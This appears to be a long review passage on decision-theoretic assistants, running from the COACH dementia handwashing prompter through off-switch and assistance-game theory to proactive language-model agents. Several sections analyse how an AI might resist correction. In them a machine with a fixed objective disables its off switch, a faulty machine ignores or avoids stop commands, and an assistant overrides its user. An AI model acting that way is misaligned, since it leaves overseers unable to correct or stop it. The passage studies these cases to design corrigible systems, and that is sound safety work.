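A simplified example with invented numbers shows why COACH needs to estimate both awareness and responsiveness. Someone has stopped moving halfway through the task. If they are aware, they will finish without help. If they aren't, they will finish only if they follow a prompt or a caregiver comes. Finishing adds 10 points. A prompt subtracts 3 points if the person is aware and 1 if not, and calling the caregiver subtracts 5.

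| Probability that the person is unaware | Chance that an unaware person follows a prompt | Wait | Prompt | Call the caregiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 8 | 6.6 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 8 | 5.8 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 4 | 5.8 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 4 | 3.4 | 5 |

In this example, COACH uses the person's likely awareness to decide whether to step in, and their likely responsiveness to decide how. It has to infer both from hand movements and pauses. If the person ignores a prompt, COACH also treats that as evidence, and may try a stronger prompt or call for help.

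In an example Hoey and colleagues give from the trial, a woman turned on the water, rinsed her hands and began to dry them without using soap. COACH's estimate of whether the water was running was uncertain, but it assigned a fairly high probability to her not being fully aware. After 31 seconds it gave the simplest prompt to use the soap. She didn't respond, so it played a video, and when she ignored that as well, it called the caregiver after a little over a minute. The caregiver pointed at the soap and the woman used it.

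COACH also has to allow for the effect of its own prompts. Someone who moves their hands away from the tap unprompted has probably turned it on, but if COACH has just prompted them to use the soap, they may have left the tap without turning it on.

### Did hidden states make the prompts better?

In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Task Assistance for Persons with Dementia*, Boger, Poupart and colleagues compared a handwashing assistant that keeps a belief about the hidden state with one that treats its best guess as fact. Electric Elves never provided this comparison, and theirs was only in simulation. Their POMDP policy scored 100.1 on average, while an MDP policy that acted on the most likely state scored 95.6. A perfect view of the state would have allowed a score of 134.2.

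The two policies differed mainly in how they treated slow people. If someone had not reacted to a prompt after two time steps, the MDP policy repeated it. The POMDP policy repeated it only if the person was probably responsive, and otherwise gave them more time. The simulated people behaved exactly as the POMDP's model assumed, which real people would not.

Hoey and colleagues ran similar simulations for the later model. The POMDP policy scored 4.8, hand-written thresholds scored 4.6, and acting on the most likely state scored 2.9. None of these differences was statistically significant. The thresholds also used COACH's belief about the person's state, so their good score suggests that planning ahead added little beyond tracking that state.

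Before testing an assistant with residents, Boger and colleagues had 30 professional caregivers rate videos of an actor playing a person with dementia. In some videos an experienced caregiver chose the prompts, and in others the MDP policy chose them and the same caregiver read them out. The raters scored the human's choices higher on all five criteria, including timing and level of detail. None suspected that a computer had chosen any of the prompts.

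### The trials with residents

The versions of COACH that researchers tested in care facilities made their decisions in different ways.

| Version | Decision method | Participants | Steps completed without a caregiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neural networks and hand-written rules | 10 | About 25% more with COACH |
| 2 | MDP | 4 | For one participant, 0.8 to 1.7 of 6 without COACH and 2.1 to 2.8 with it |
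| 3 | POMDP | 6 | For the five with moderate dementia, 4.4 of 5 without COACH and 4.9 with it |

*The Use of an Intelligent Prompting System for People with Dementia*, by Mihailidis, Boger and colleagues, is a case study of the participant in the second row. "Mrs. Smith" was 84 and had severe Alzheimer's disease. She completed more steps in both periods with COACH and needed less help from the caregiver, although she responded to only 6% of its 325 prompts. COACH prompted her on 41 of the 63 occasions when she had done nothing wrong, an error rate of 65%. The case study gives this rate as 6.5%, probably because of a misplaced decimal point.

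*The COACH prompting system to assist older adults with dementia through handwashing* (Mihailidis, Boger and colleagues, 2008) reports the trial of the POMDP version. Each participant washed their hands once every weekday for eight weeks, alternating two weeks without COACH and two weeks with it. A caregiver prompted them as usual during the weeks without COACH, but during the other weeks waited in the hallway and came in only if COACH called or the person seemed to need help.

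| Participant | Caregiver interactions per wash without COACH | With COACH |
|---|---|---|
| S1, severe dementia | 15.2 | 15.6 |
| S3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| S4 | 2.0 | 0 |
| S5 | 4.1 | 1.3 |
| S6 | 0.2 | 0 |
| S8 | 2.1 | 1.9 |

For the five people with moderate dementia, the abstract reports 60% fewer interactions, while a table in the article gives 66%. The individual figures work out to a reduction of about 61%. More than nine-tenths of that reduction came from participants S4 and S5. Two of the others had already needed almost no help, and S8 often refused COACH's prompts to use soap but would use it when a person asked.

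The improvement went away when the researchers removed COACH and came back when they reintroduced it, so practice alone is unlikely to explain it. The prompts can't explain all of it either, because the five participants completed about 46 more steps by themselves in 100 washes with COACH than they would have at their usual rate, and only 25 steps followed a prompt. Mihailidis and colleagues suggest that COACH may have helped by waiting, because people sometimes resumed after a pause longer than most caregivers would allow. The researchers could have tested this with a period in which the caregiver waited outside and COACH gave no prompts.

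COACH also gave many unnecessary prompts, 152 of the 299 in the trial. These confused or irritated some participants, and one told the machine to "shut up". Participants who obeyed an unnecessary prompt often went back to an earlier step and then needed the caregiver.

More than a third of the unnecessary prompts occurred because the designers had let COACH's belief drift slowly from "finished" back to "hands not washed". The drift allowed COACH to recover if it had wrongly classified someone as finished. But 59 times, when a person dried their hands slowly, the belief drifted far enough for COACH to prompt them to use the soap again. The researchers planned to end the session once the estimated probability that the hands were clean and dry was high enough.

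The trials therefore give some evidence that a POMDP assistant can help people with moderate dementia, but not that it helps them more than an MDP would. The third version also had better hand tracking, new recordings and video prompts, and each version was tested with different participants. Boger and colleagues wrote that trials comparing the MDP and POMDP policies were under way, but the 2008 article compares the POMDP version only with a caregiver.

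### Later prompting systems

Other groups have extended the idea to more activities. *The tool in the brain* describes TEBRA, which helps people with dementia brush their teeth, and CogWatch, which is meant to help people make tea and brush their teeth when they have difficulty carrying out familiar actions.

Recognising what the person is doing remains difficult. *An Assistive Technology System that Provides Personalized Dressing Support* reports criticism that mathematical predictions of behaviour have been too poor to guide the design of systems for people with dementia. It argues that reminders alone are not enough and that a prompting system needs to know which stage of dressing the person has reached.

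Some designers avoid the problem by letting the person or a relative control the prompts. *Optimizing Technology-Based Prompts for Supporting People Living With Dementia* cites a review of 30 studies of prompting systems. The systems ranged from automatic ones like COACH to apps in which the user presses "next" after each step. Pressing "next" removes most of the uncertainty about progress, but the user has to remember to press it.

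The goal is also not always as certain as COACH assumes. According to Mihailidis and colleagues, participants in earlier studies sometimes washed the towel or their face instead of their hands, so many of the prompts begin by reminding people what they are doing. Fern and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of model, so that an assistant infers both what someone is trying to do and how they respond to help.

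## Does the assistant still defer when its model of the user is wrong?

Many of COACH's unnecessary prompts came from a single bad assumption in its model. An office assistant's model contains dozens of assumptions, such as how often the user answers, how fast they work and how much they mind an interruption. These assumptions affect the quality of the assistant's help and also determine when it leaves a decision to the user.

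### Where the numbers come from

Designers usually begin with an expert's estimates. In *Reinforcement Learning with Limited Reinforcement*, Doshi, Pineau and Roy (2008) point out that a POMDP often needs many parameters that are hard to set from domain knowledge alone. An expert may be confident that users dislike interruptions without knowing whether the penalty should be 0.5 or 1.5.

Records of past behaviour are more useful for estimating probabilities, such as how often someone replies on a Monday, than for estimating rewards, because they show what the user did but not how much it mattered to them. Asking users to put numbers on their rewards doesn't solve this, because Doshi and colleagues say that accurate numerical feedback is especially hard to get from people.

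Fern and colleagues expect that an assistant will usually start with no records of its user, because designers deploy it for many people they know nothing about. Their assistant initially assumes that the user is nearly rational, and it also learns how often each goal comes up.

The Electric Elves assistants learned how likely each user was to answer a message within five minutes. The learning worked, but the assistants changed their behaviour without warning, which unsettled users. For example, an assistant could suddenly stop asking before each change, even though its user had come to rely on being asked. The researchers later let users set constraints that learning could not override.

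### What deferring is worth

An assistant that maximises expected reward defers because the user knows something it doesn't. Suppose it could decline an invitation for the user. Declining is worth 2 if the user would want to decline and −3 if not, and the user knows which. If the probability that the user would want to decline is 0.6, declining without asking is worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 3 = 0, the same as doing nothing. If the user decides, the assistant declines only when the user wants it to, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2.

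At a probability of 0.99, acting alone is worth 1.95 and deferring is worth 1.98. The advantage of deferring has shrunk to 0.03, so even a penalty of 0.1 for interrupting the user makes the assistant act alone.

That is the right choice if the 0.99 is accurate. If the true figure for such invitations is 0.6, the assistant earns 0 on average when it could have earned 1.1 by asking. It also gets fewer chances to correct the figure, because it has stopped asking the user, whose answers would reveal the mistake.

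### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) apply the same reasoning in *The Off-Switch Game* to whether a machine would let people switch it off. A machine with a fixed objective has a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't achieve the objective once it is off. They propose making the machine uncertain about what its user wants.

In the game, the assistant can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the user either allows the action or switches the assistant off. The action is worth $U$ to the user, who knows this value, while the assistant has only a probability distribution over it. Switching off is worth 0. If the user allows the action exactly when $U$ is not negative, waiting beats the assistant's best alternative by

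$$\Delta = \min\{\Pr(U>0)\,E[U \mid U>0],\;\; \Pr(U<0)\,E[-U \mid U<0]\}$$

The first term is the loss from switching off when the action would have been good, and the second is the loss from acting when it would have been bad. Neither can be negative, and both are positive as long as the assistant gives some probability to each case, so it has a reason to wait however confident it is. For the invitation, the formula gives the smaller of $2p$ and $3(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the user would want it declined.

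The result depends on the user's choice carrying information about $U$. If the switch were triggered at random, waiting would never beat the better of the other two options.

It also requires that asking carries no penalty. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) credits Freedman and Gleave (2022) with showing that the main results fail without this assumption. The invitation example shows why, since any fixed penalty for asking exceeds $3(1-p)$ once $p$ is close enough to 1.

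Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider users who make mistakes, mostly when little is at stake. Such a user allows the action with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-U/\beta}}$$

where a larger $\beta$ means more mistakes. With $\beta = 1$, the user allows an action worth 2 in 88% of cases and one worth −3 in 5%. The table shows what the assistant gains by deferring when asking is free.

| Probability that the action is good | Best value without the user | Gain from a user who never errs | Gain from a user with $\beta = 1$ |
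|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 1.50 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| 0.99 | 1.95 | 0.03 | −0.21 |

Above a probability of about 0.92, the assistant does better by ignoring this user. People sometimes want a system to ignore its user. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the child an off switch.

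If the assistant's belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the gain from waiting becomes

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,E[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,\Pr(C)$$

Here $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the user allows the action, $\pi'(U)$ is how fast that probability rises with $U$, and $C$ is the event that the user overrides the assistant's best guess. The first term grows with the assistant's uncertainty and with how closely the user's choices follow the action's value. The second term is the loss the assistant would expect if the overrides were random.

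Making $\sigma$ very large ensures that the assistant always waits, but it also makes the assistant ignore good evidence about what the user wants. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the assistant was most useful when its uncertainty matched the real uncertainty, and extra uncertainty reduced its value faster when it had more actions to choose from.

### Misleading answers

Even a user who knows exactly what they want may give an answer that the assistant misreads. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, considers an assistant that may book an expensive hotel. It treats every value between −10 and 90 as equally likely, so booking without asking is worth 40. With a perfectly reliable answer, asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. If the answer is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, asking is worth

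$$40.5 - 41\varepsilon$$

The assistant books the hotel without asking once more than about 1.2% of answers are misleading. In the invitation example at a probability of 0.6, deferring keeps its advantage until half the answers are wrong.

Neth distinguishes listening to the user from deferring to them. An assistant that may overrule the user's answer loses nothing by listening to it. But when 2% of answers are misleading, the assistant books the hotel whatever the user says, because after a "no" there is still a 16% chance that the user wants the hotel, and the gain from a good booking is much larger than the loss from a bad one.

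This is sensible if the assistant's starting probabilities are reasonable, but Neth replies that these are presumably as hard to specify as the reward function. The off-switch game was attractive because designers could get the objective partly wrong and still rely on the user to correct the assistant. When answers are misleading, designers have to get the starting probabilities right instead.

### Errors that remove the reason to ask

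Suppose a designer enters +3 instead of −3 as the value of wrongly declining an invitation. The assistant still interprets answers correctly, but when the user says they want to attend, it calculates that declining is worth 3 instead of 2, so the user's answer makes declining more attractive. It also assigns no value to asking, because no answer would change what it does.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) uses a sign error like this to challenge the off-switch argument. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is an early name for the framework behind the off-switch game.) A machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on the user's preferences. In 10% of cases, an error in the machine's reward function turns the −50 into +54.

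So in 5% of all cases, the risky action is harmful and the machine is faulty. The machine then takes that action whatever the user recommends, which contributes −2.5 to the average result. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the other cases can't offset this loss, and the average is negative whatever the user does. Adding a stop command doesn't help, because the faulty machine has no reason to obey it.

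If the designers instead hard-code the machine to obey, the user can recommend the safe action and then order the machine to stop if it goes the wrong way. A working machine earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, for an average of 0.9. But this works only if the machine can't avoid the situation in which the command applies. Otherwise, the faulty machine avoids that situation and the loss occurs again.

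Carey also tries rewarding the machine for stopping. If the reward is large, a working machine shuts down too, and nobody benefits from it. If the reward exactly replaces what the machine would have earned by continuing, the machine accepts the stop command when avoiding it would slightly reduce its total reward, and avoids the command when that would slightly increase the total.

These examples break the theorem's assumption that the machine's probabilities and rewards are right, so they don't contradict the theorem. A comment on *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* points out that any method can fail if someone implements it wrongly. Carey answers that people need a stop button most when the rest of the system has failed, so the button shouldn't depend on the rest of the system being right.

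A wrong starting probability can do as much damage as a wrong reward, and zero is the worst case. Suppose the assistant's sign of progress is right 70% of the time. If the assistant starts with a probability of 0.01 that the user is behind, six "behind" readings in a row raise it to 0.62. If it starts with zero, and the user's state doesn't change, the belief update multiplies each new piece of evidence by zero. The probability then stays at zero even after a hundred such readings or a message from the user saying "I'm behind".

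The assistant can also be wrong about how the user makes decisions. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) studies people who are still learning which option they like. In its simulations, an assistant with the right model of the user's learning improved most users' results, while one that ignored the learning could do worse than no assistant. An office assistant could make this mistake with someone who is trying out three meeting times if it took the first week's choice as a settled preference and fixed the meeting at that time.

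### Learning what the user wants while helping

The off-switch game is a small example of an assistance game, in which the assistant and the user share a reward that only the user fully knows. Fern and colleagues' hidden-goal model is another early version. Given a fixed model of how the user behaves, finding the assistant's best policy again means solving a POMDP.

Shah and colleagues argued in 2020 that assistance games are better than learning a reward separately. The main alternative to assistance games, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains an AI model to produce outputs that people rate highly. According to Garber and colleagues' summary of the argument, an assistance game uses a single policy to learn the reward and act on it, which can lead the assistant to seek information on its own. The assistant can begin with work that suits every likely preference and ask about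 the rest when the answer would affect what it does next.

The combined policy still needs a good model of the user, because the assistant uses that model to interpret what the user does and to predict how they will react to its help.

Until recently, researchers could solve only very small assistance games. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) trains an assistant to help build houses in Minecraft, with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. A neural network predicts the rewards and the user's next actions, and a tree search uses these predictions to choose the assistant's actions.

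With a simulated user, the assistant cut the number of blocks the user had to place or break from 200 to 158, while the share of the house they completed rose from 71% to 80%. It also significantly reduced the work of real participants, who rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human assistant. When it built walls too high and the user broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

This is good evidence that an assistant can learn from corrections without a special rule for them. But the test was forgiving, because a wrong block lost only as much as a right one gained, and either player could remove the wrong block. Laidlaw and colleagues also warn that an assistant with a poor model of how people communicate could do badly with real users.

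Sometimes a correction can't arrive in time. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, study a robot and a person who take turns placing blocks to build one of two Tetris shapes, when only the person knows which. After two blocks, shape A needs the next block on the side, while shape B needs one block on the side and one on top, in either order.

Suppose the person wants A and puts a block on the side. A "literal" robot, which assumes that people act as if they were working alone, calculates that someone who wants A would always do this and someone who wants B would do it half the time. If it gave A a probability of $b$ before the move, its new probability is

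$$b' = \frac{b}{b + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-b)} = \frac{2b}{1+b}$$

If $b$ is below one third, $b'$ is below one half, so the robot puts the last block on top and completes B. If the person puts a block on top instead, the robot adds one on the side and again completes B. The person therefore cannot prevent B once the robot gives it a probability of more than two thirds. The robot started with an ordinary probability for the true goal, but the task ended before the evidence could outweigh that starting probability.

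Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose a "pragmatic" robot, which assumes the user chooses moves partly to inform it. A user who wanted B could have put the block on top, which fits only B, so the robot treats a block on the side as evidence for A. They prove that the robot identifies the goal in one step in games where the user's moves can distinguish the goals this way.

The pragmatic robot will be wrong about a person who wants B and happens to place the side block first. Earlier researchers had criticised such robots for relying on this assumption about people. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac answer that a pragmatic robot still responds more to what people do than a literal one does, even if its model of them is inaccurate. In the block game, the person has a move for each shape with the pragmatic robot but may have none with the literal robot.

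Another recent paper, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, gives the first provably efficient learning algorithms for assistants that help the same user many times. It measures "assistance regret", which is how much less reward the assistant and user get than they would have with the best joint policy chosen in hindsight. This measure suits an assistant that handles hundreds of routine requests, but it is less reassuring for a single irreversible decision, because the assistant may learn from a mistake only after it has done the damage.

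### When the assistant knows something that the user doesn't

In the original off-switch game, the user knows everything that the assistant knows. Garber and colleagues drop this assumption and find that the assistant can sometimes be right to act without deferring to the user, even when the user is perfectly rational and its model of the user is correct.

In the paper's example, an assistant has code that deletes a user's files. The user knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and the assistant knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations of versions are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

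| User's operating system | Value of running legacy code | Value of running modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, a user with version 1.0 expects −1 on average and refuses, while a user with version 2.0 expects 2 on average and agrees. The pair then earns an average of (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code at once and asks only about modern code, the pair earns an average of (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75, and no other policy does better.

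The assistant can defer less when the user is better informed. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, if the user knows only the first digit of the version number, the best policy is always to ask, which earns 1. If the user knows the full number, always asking earns 7/6, but asking about only one of the two kinds of code earns 4/3. Under the latter policy, the user can infer the kind of code from being asked, and a better-informed user can make more use of that information.

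Garber and colleagues also let the assistant and the user exchange messages. In the first example, if the assistant tells the user which kind of code it has, the user can refuse exactly the two bad combinations. The pair then earns (3 + 5) / 4 = 2, more than under any policy without messages. In general, if the assistant can pass on everything it has observed, always deferring is among the best policies. This is not guaranteed when the channel is limited, and adding one more possible message can even make the assistant defer less.

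An office assistant can usually explain what it knows, so it has less reason to act alone than the assistant in the example. But a busy user may read only the first line of the explanation, which again limits what the assistant can communicate. The model also assumes that the user and assistant share the same rewards, that asking carries no penalty, that there is only one decision, and that both know how the game works.

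### Rules that don't depend on the model

The constraints in Electric Elves protected users from mistakes in what the assistants had learned. A rule about the hidden state, such as "never take my task away when I'm on track", gives less protection. If the assistant wrongly assigns zero probability to the user being on track, even a reward of minus infinity for breaking the rule won't stop it from taking the task away.

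Suppose that in the invitation example the assistant must always ask before declining, each question subtracts 0.1 from the reward, and the user's answer is binding. When the assistant's probability of 0.99 is right, the rule lowers the expected reward by 0.07 per decision, from 1.95 for acting alone to 1.88 for asking. When the true probability is 0.6, the rule raises the expected reward by 1.1. The rule is therefore worth having if the true probability is 0.6 in more than about 6% of the cases where the assistant estimates 0.99. It works equally well against the sign error, because the assistant has to ask regardless of its rewards.

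Carey recommends a small module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that detects a stop command and overrides everything else. The rest of the system must also have no incentive to remove or avoid the module, and the examples with hard-coded obedience show that this is the harder part.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) makes deference a separate value that takes priority over the task, so deference doesn't depend on the assistant being uncertain about the user's preferences. Nayebi also proves that an assistant can respond to every correction without benefiting its user, and can benefit its user without being responsive to corrections. A binding rule guarantees only that the assistant follows the user's answer, and the user may still choose badly.

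Users also can't check everything. *The Oversight Game* (2025) studies only when to apply a person's limited oversight, not how to learn what the person wants.

### Questions about the model itself

Doshi and colleagues make the unknown parameters part of the hidden state. Their assistant keeps a sample of possible models, each with a weight, and works out the best action under each one. The expected loss of an action is

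$$\text{loss}(a) = \sum_i w_i\,\big[Q_i(b_i,a_i^*) - Q_i(b_i,a)\big]$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of model $i$, $b_i$ is the belief under that model, $a_i^*$ is its best action, and $Q_i$ is the value of taking an action and behaving optimally afterwards. If even the action with the smallest expected loss would lose more than a question costs, the assistant asks an expert whether it should take the action it thinks best.

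Suppose the assistant is at the last step of the two-step example and the probability that the user is behind is 0.4. Reassigning the task incurs a loss of 5. A missed deadline incurs a loss of either 10 or 20, and the assistant gives each value a weight of one half.

- If a missed deadline costs 10, leaving the task alone costs 4 on average, so reassigning would lose 1.
- If it costs 20, leaving the task alone costs 8 on average and would lose 3.

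The expected loss is 0.5 for reassigning the task and 1.5 for leaving it alone. The assistant should therefore ask "Should I reassign it?" if asking adds a loss of less than 0.5. If a team leader who has seen the same signs of progress says no, the assistant learns that the loss from a missed deadline is 10 and doesn't have to ask about this again.

In simulations on four standard problems, Doshi and colleagues compared this assistant with one that learned without asking questions and one that didn't learn. The table shows how far each fell short of the best policy, so lower numbers are better.

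| Problem | No learning | Learning without questions | Learning with questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 46.5 | 50.7 | 33.3 |
| Shuttle | 10.0 | 10.0 | 2.0 |
| Gridworld | 33.1 | 102 | 21.4 |
| Hallway | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.08 |

Experience alone didn't improve the results on any of the four problems, and on Gridworld it made them much worse. Asking helped on all four, but Hallway was at first too large to learn, and after 50 attempts the assistant was still asking at nearly every step. The researchers had to tell it which positions could follow each position.

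The simulated expert always answered and knew the true model. Doshi and colleagues call it a strong assumption that the expert always answers, though a reasonable one for some collaborative tasks. A user who doesn't reply, or who doesn't know how likely the deadline is to slip, can't give the advice the method needs.

The method can also underestimate the expected loss if most of the sampled models agree because they are wrong in similar ways. Doshi and colleagues reduce this problem by drawing new models after each task. On Shuttle they used 200 models, although their own error formula gave a figure of more than 3,000.

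### Planning for the worst case

A more cautious designer could give the assistant a range for each uncertain number and have it choose the action whose worst result within that range is best. In the invitation example, suppose the probability that the user wants to decline is between 0.6 and 0.99. In the worst case, acting alone is worth 0 and asking is worth 1.1, so the assistant asks. If it had averaged over the range instead, it might have acted alone.

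But if the range runs from 0 to 0.99, the worst case is that the user never wants to decline. Asking then only loses 0.1, so the assistant does nothing, whoever the user is.

An assistant can also stop asking questions because it is cautious about how often the user will answer. In the two-step example at a belief of 0.4, asking is better than waiting if the user answers 80% of the time, but not if they answer 20% of the time. A cautious assistant that knows only that the rate lies between these figures plans for 20%, so it waits. It does this even with a user who would have answered promptly, and it won't learn that user's actual rate unless something else makes it ask.

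Neth raises the related problem that assistants that give extra weight to bad outcomes may avoid information altogether, because they also give extra weight to the chance that it will mislead them. A designer who wants a cautious assistant to keep asking may therefore need to apply the caution to its actions and use the most likely estimates of how well the user answers.

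## Can language-model assistants judge when to act, ask or stay silent?

COACH could help with only one activity, and its designers had to list the possible states and prompts in advance. An assistant built on a large language model doesn't need such a list. With access to email, files or a web browser, it can attempt almost any office task that someone can describe. But it still can't observe what the user has left unsaid, or whether help would be welcome, so it faces the same choice between acting, asking and waiting.

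Some researchers use the POMDP only to describe this problem. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) surveys assistants that start helping without an instruction. It calls the POMDP an "analytical language" and doesn't assume that existing assistants solve one. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) and *Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describe their tasks as POMDPs and then test ready-made models on them. *Ask Now, Use Later* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem with the same parts: hidden preferences, questions that reveal them, and a penalty for asking.

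Other researchers use this kind of model to define what they train an assistant to do. In *IntentRL*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) train a model to ask what the user wants before a long research task. In *PASK*, Xie, Hu and colleagues (2026) aim to maximise the value of help, minus a penalty for interrupting, when the user's need is hidden. Whatever either assistant has learned about when to speak is spread through the weights of a neural network, and neither computes explicit probabilities for the hidden state when it runs.

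The assistant in *Aura* (Schuchert and Holz, 2026) keeps an explicit belief, a set of probabilities that it updates while the user reads and uses to choose its next action.

### Silent, ask, assist and act

The framework by Tang and colleagues has four modes. The assistant can stay silent, ask a question, assist by offering something the user can ignore, or act by using a tool or changing something outside the conversation. This table compares the framework with the task management problem.

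| Part of the model | Wait, ask and reassign | Proactive service framework |
|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing for now | Wait | Silent |
| Getting information | Ask about progress | Ask about goals, preferences, evidence or permission |
| Help the user can ignore | None | Assist, for example with a draft |
| Changing something | Reassign the task | Act |
| Hidden state | Progress, and whether colleagues are free | Progress, goals, need for help, interruptibility and long-term effects |
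| Observations | Progress readings and answers | Also refusals, corrections and undone actions |
| Horizon | Steps until the deadline | No fixed end, but later rewards count less |
| Forbidden actions | A reward of minus infinity | Removed from the available actions |

Staying silent is the same as waiting, because its value includes the chance to step in later. The assistant stays silent unless another permitted action is worth more.

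The reward for one step keeps the different kinds of harm apart:

$$r = B_{\text{task}} + \beta B_{\text{long}} - \lambda_I C_{\text{interrupt}} - \lambda_Q C_{\text{ask}} - \lambda_E C_{\text{execute}} - \lambda_P C_{\text{privacy}}$$

The two $B$ terms are the immediate benefit to the task and the long-term benefit that the user would endorse. The four $C$ terms are the costs of interrupting, of answering questions, of taking and undoing wrong actions, and of lost privacy. Each has its own weight.

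In the two-step example, a single penalty of 0.5 covered every drawback of asking a question, and there was no penalty for intruding on the user's privacy. An assistant that could find out how the report was going by reading the user's messages would always prefer that to asking. With a privacy penalty, it has to weigh reading the messages against interrupting the user.

A ledger separate from the belief records what the user has authorised, for what purpose and until when. Only a verified event, such as the user giving or withdrawing consent, changes it. A user who has accepted five suggestions in a row will probably like the sixth, but hasn't authorised it. If the assistant doesn't know whether it has authorisation, it may ask for permission but may not take an external action, however useful the action looks.

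An authorised action must also pass a risk test. If $L(s,a)$ is the severe loss from action $a$ in state $s$, and $H$ is the largest loss the designers accept, the action is available only if

$$\Pr_{s \sim b}\,[L(s,a) > H] \le \epsilon$$

In the two-step example, a user's rule against having a task reassigned while they were on track stopped the assistant from reassigning it even when it was 99% sure that the user was behind. With $\epsilon = 0.02$, the assistant could reassign the task once it was 98% sure. The designers set that threshold directly rather than through the size of a penalty. However, the test uses the assistant's own probabilities, so an overconfident assistant passes it too easily, a weakness the ledger doesn't have.

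This example of the four modes uses invented values. Asking leads to the same action if the user says yes, but the question itself lowers the value by 1.

| Mode | Value if the user needs help | Value if not | Best when the probability of need is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 0 | 0 | below 0.14 |
| Assist | 3 | −0.5 | 0.14 to 0.33 |
| Ask | 4 | −1 | 0.33 to 0.83 |
| Act | 5 | −6 | above 0.83 |

Without permission to act, the assistant also asks above 0.83. At 0.9 this lowers the expected value from 3.9 to 3.5.

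The thresholds depend on how useful the assistant's help is. If its drafts are poor, so that a needed draft is worth 1 instead of 3, assisting is never the best choice and the assistant starts asking when the probability of need reaches 0.2. Tang and colleagues therefore warn against using a fixed threshold on that probability, as many assistants do. They also point out that asking, assisting and acting have no natural order. A question can disturb someone more than a draft they can ignore.

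### Choosing a question by its value

The same framework gives the net value of a question $q$. If other effects of asking are left out, it is

$$E_y\,[V(b^{q,y})] - V(b) - C(q)$$

where $y$ is the answer, $b^{q,y}$ is the belief after that answer, $V$ is the value of the best decision available, and $C(q)$ is the burden of the question. A question whose answer would change nothing may still be worth asking out of politeness.

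This differs from Bayesian experimental design, which typically picks the question expected to reduce uncertainty the most, measured in bits. Wu and colleagues trace work on choosing questions from a 2002 POMDP by Craig Boutilier to BED-LLM, a 2026 method that applies Bayesian experimental design to language models.

Suppose an assistant has finished a report and could send it to a client. As far as it knows, the client is equally likely to prefer PDF or Word, and there is a 10% chance that the report is confidential. Asking about the format would remove 1 bit of uncertainty, but the answer is worth nothing because the assistant can attach both formats. Asking about confidentiality would remove only 0.47 bits, but the answer could change whether the assistant sends the report. If sending it is worth 1 when it isn't confidential and −20 when it is, the assistant should hold it back unless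 it gets an answer. There is a 90% chance that the answer will allow it to send the report, so the question is worth 0.9 before accounting for the interruption.

The calculation is short here because each question has two possible answers. But a user can reply to a language model with any text, so a program would have to sample likely replies and estimate what the assistant could achieve after each.

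### PASK: silence, quick help or full help

PASK follows the text of a meeting, a lesson or an everyday conversation. After each new piece of text, it chooses whether to stay silent, give quick help based on the conversation so far (such as explaining a term), or give full help. For full help, it first searches its records about the user, and it can still stay silent after the search. It can't ask the user questions.

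Xie and colleagues trained IntentFlow, the part that makes this choice, from the model Qwen3-30B-A3B. They trained it first on 100,000 synthetic examples, then on 2,000 real sessions. In the second stage, fixed rules rewarded correct format and timing, while another language model scored whether the help matched a reference answer, was plausible and was necessary. These scores substitute for the original objective but don't include its weight on interruptions, so nobody can tell from them how strongly the trained model avoids interrupting.

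The test used 100 other real sessions with 3,936 turns, 42% of which called for help. Each model ran with three prompts that encouraged or discouraged interruptions to different degrees, and the table gives each model's best result.

| Model | Correct when help was needed | Correct when it wasn't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntentFlow | 83.1% | 85.2% | 84.2% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 83.3% | 78.3% | 80.8% |
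| GPT-5-Mini | 66.5% | 88.0% | 77.2% |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 38.9% | 93.4% | 66.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 32.3% | 90.9% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, untrained for this | 28.8% | 88.9% | 58.9% |

Training clearly helped, and it kept performance steadier over long conversations. Between the first four turns and turns 57 to 60, Gemini-3-Flash fell from 85.6% to 70.8%, and IntentFlow fell from 86.1% to 81.8%. But IntentFlow had an advantage because it was trained on sessions from the same collection as the test sessions.

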